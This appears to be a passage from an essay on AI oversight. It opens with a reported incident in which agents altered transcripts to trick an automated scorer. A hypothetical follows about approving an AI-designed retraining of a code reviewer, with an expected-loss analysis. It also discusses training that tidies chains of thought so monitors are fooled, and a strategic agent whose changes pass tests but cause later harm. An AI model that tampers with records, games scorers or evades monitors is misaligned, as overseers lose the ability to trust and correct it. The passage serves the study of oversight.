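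Potts predicted in July, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen the transcripts, that the reasoning would contain a detailed record of what the agents did, and said the field should radically rethink chain-of-thought monitoring if it did not. He was right, and the agents were often very explicit. But the agents that wrote about altering their transcripts were trying to trick an automated scorer, not people, and showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. The incident is therefore good evidence that overseers can learn the motives of agents that aren't trying to hide them from human readers, but much weaker evidence that they can do so when agents are trying to hide them.

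The record was also imperfect. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only in small ways. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI's later guidelines recommend storing transcripts in a form that nobody can edit, which would prevent agents from altering them but would not stop OpenAI from removing information from a report.

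Knowing the agents' goals doesn't explain why training gave them those goals. The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. To identify causes, OpenAI's guidelines propose experiments in which researchers remove a suspected cause or rerun the model many times.

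In an invented example, investigators restart 200 agents from the moment just before each one joined an attack, and 120 join again. When the investigators restart the same agents with only their impossible tasks replaced by solvable ones, 30 join. The impossible tasks evidently contributed, because the rate fell from 60% to 15%. But they don't explain why 30 agents still joined, so removing impossible tasks alone would leave a quarter of the problem.

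### An AI-designed training change

Approving a change that an AI system has designed is the hardest task to match to a standard, because tests can check only part of the system's claim about the change. In the earlier example, a company's code reviewer approved every patch from a trusted account. Suppose the company asks an AI research agent to fix the reviewer. The agent proposes to hide the marks that identify accounts and retrain the reviewer on 20,000 old patches, each labelled by whether it later caused a fault. It explains that the change is safe because, without the marks, the reviewer will have to judge the code.

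The explanation is plausible, and the retrained reviewer makes the right decision on 98% of old patches that the agent held out of training. But suppose employees with trusted accounts all format their code in the company's style, and the reviewer has learned to approve that style. The style predicts the right decision on old patches nearly as well as the account marks did.

An overseer can discover this without looking inside the model. She asks a programmer to reformat 300 faulty patches in the company's style without changing what the code does. If the agent's explanation is right, the reviewer should reject them all. The reviewer approves them, so the overseer turns down the change.

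The agent now proposes to reformat every patch automatically before the reviewer sees it. It gives the same explanation, which is still wrong. The reviewer doesn't follow what the code does, but has learned to recognise several hundred patterns that often appear in faulty code. This time, however, it rejects all 3,000 faulty patches that the overseer's team has collected, including many that the team wrote to confuse it. The overseer could accept this change, despite the unfaithful explanation, if all of the following were true:

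1. The team wrote down what the explanation predicted before the test, including cases where a rival explanation predicted something else.
2. People who had no part in the proposal chose the test patches, and some of those patches broke the usual correlations.
3. The team tried the change on a copy first, and kept the old version so that it could go back.
4. The team recorded what it had tested, and an automatic alert goes off when patches of a new kind arrive.
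5. Another safeguard limits the damage from a bad patch and doesn't depend on the explanation.
6. Nothing suggests that the reviewer behaves differently when it recognises a test.
7. The change leaves the checks themselves alone, including the tests, the monitors and the records.

OpenAI followed something like the third condition in August 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. This condition is useful but not enough alone, because a small run can't reveal problems that appear only at full size.

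The fifth condition matters because of what errors cost. Let r be the highest plausible rate at which faulty patches get through, n the number of faulty patches that arrive before the next round of tests, and c the cost of each one that gets through. Then

expected loss ≤ r × n × c

After 3,000 rejections without a mistake, the overseer can be 95% confident that r is no more than about one in 1,000. If 50 faulty patches arrive each week and the team repeats the tests every four weeks, n is 200, so she expects at most 0.2 to get through between tests. If each one costs £2,000 to fix, the expected loss is at most £400. Almost any company would accept that loss without asking how the reviewer works.

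If one bad patch could give an attacker control of the company's servers and cost £20 million, the same evidence is consistent with an expected loss of £4 million. Reducing that to £400 by testing alone would take about 30 million faulty patches without a mistake. It would be far cheaper to run new code where it can't reach the servers, which lowers c, and the explanation would then not need to be faithful. If nobody can contain the damage, the overseer needs to know how the reviewer decides, to work out which faulty patches would get past it.

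The calculation also fails if an attacker learns the reviewer's patterns and writes patches that avoid them, because r could then be close to 1. She needs a faithful explanation here too, because she has to find the gap before the attacker does.

Overseers could easily overlook the seventh condition. Suppose the agent proposes instead to reward an AI system for tidier chains of thought, saying this will make the system easier to monitor. Such training can clean up the text without changing the behaviour, so the overseer can't check the proposal by reading the chains of thought afterwards. The same applies to a change that makes a model better at recognising tests. The overseer would need evidence from outside the text, such as planted violations, and should refuse the change without it.

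Why the agent proposed a change is a separate question from whether the change is safe. A strategic agent could choose a change that passes every test on the overseer's list and causes harm only later. Having a different model look for such harm would help, as would preferring the simpler of two changes that work about equally well. If the agent proposes a training change that improves the reviewer by half a percentage point but that nobody in the company can understand, the overseer can ask for one she can check, without having to settle whether the agent's explanation is faithful.
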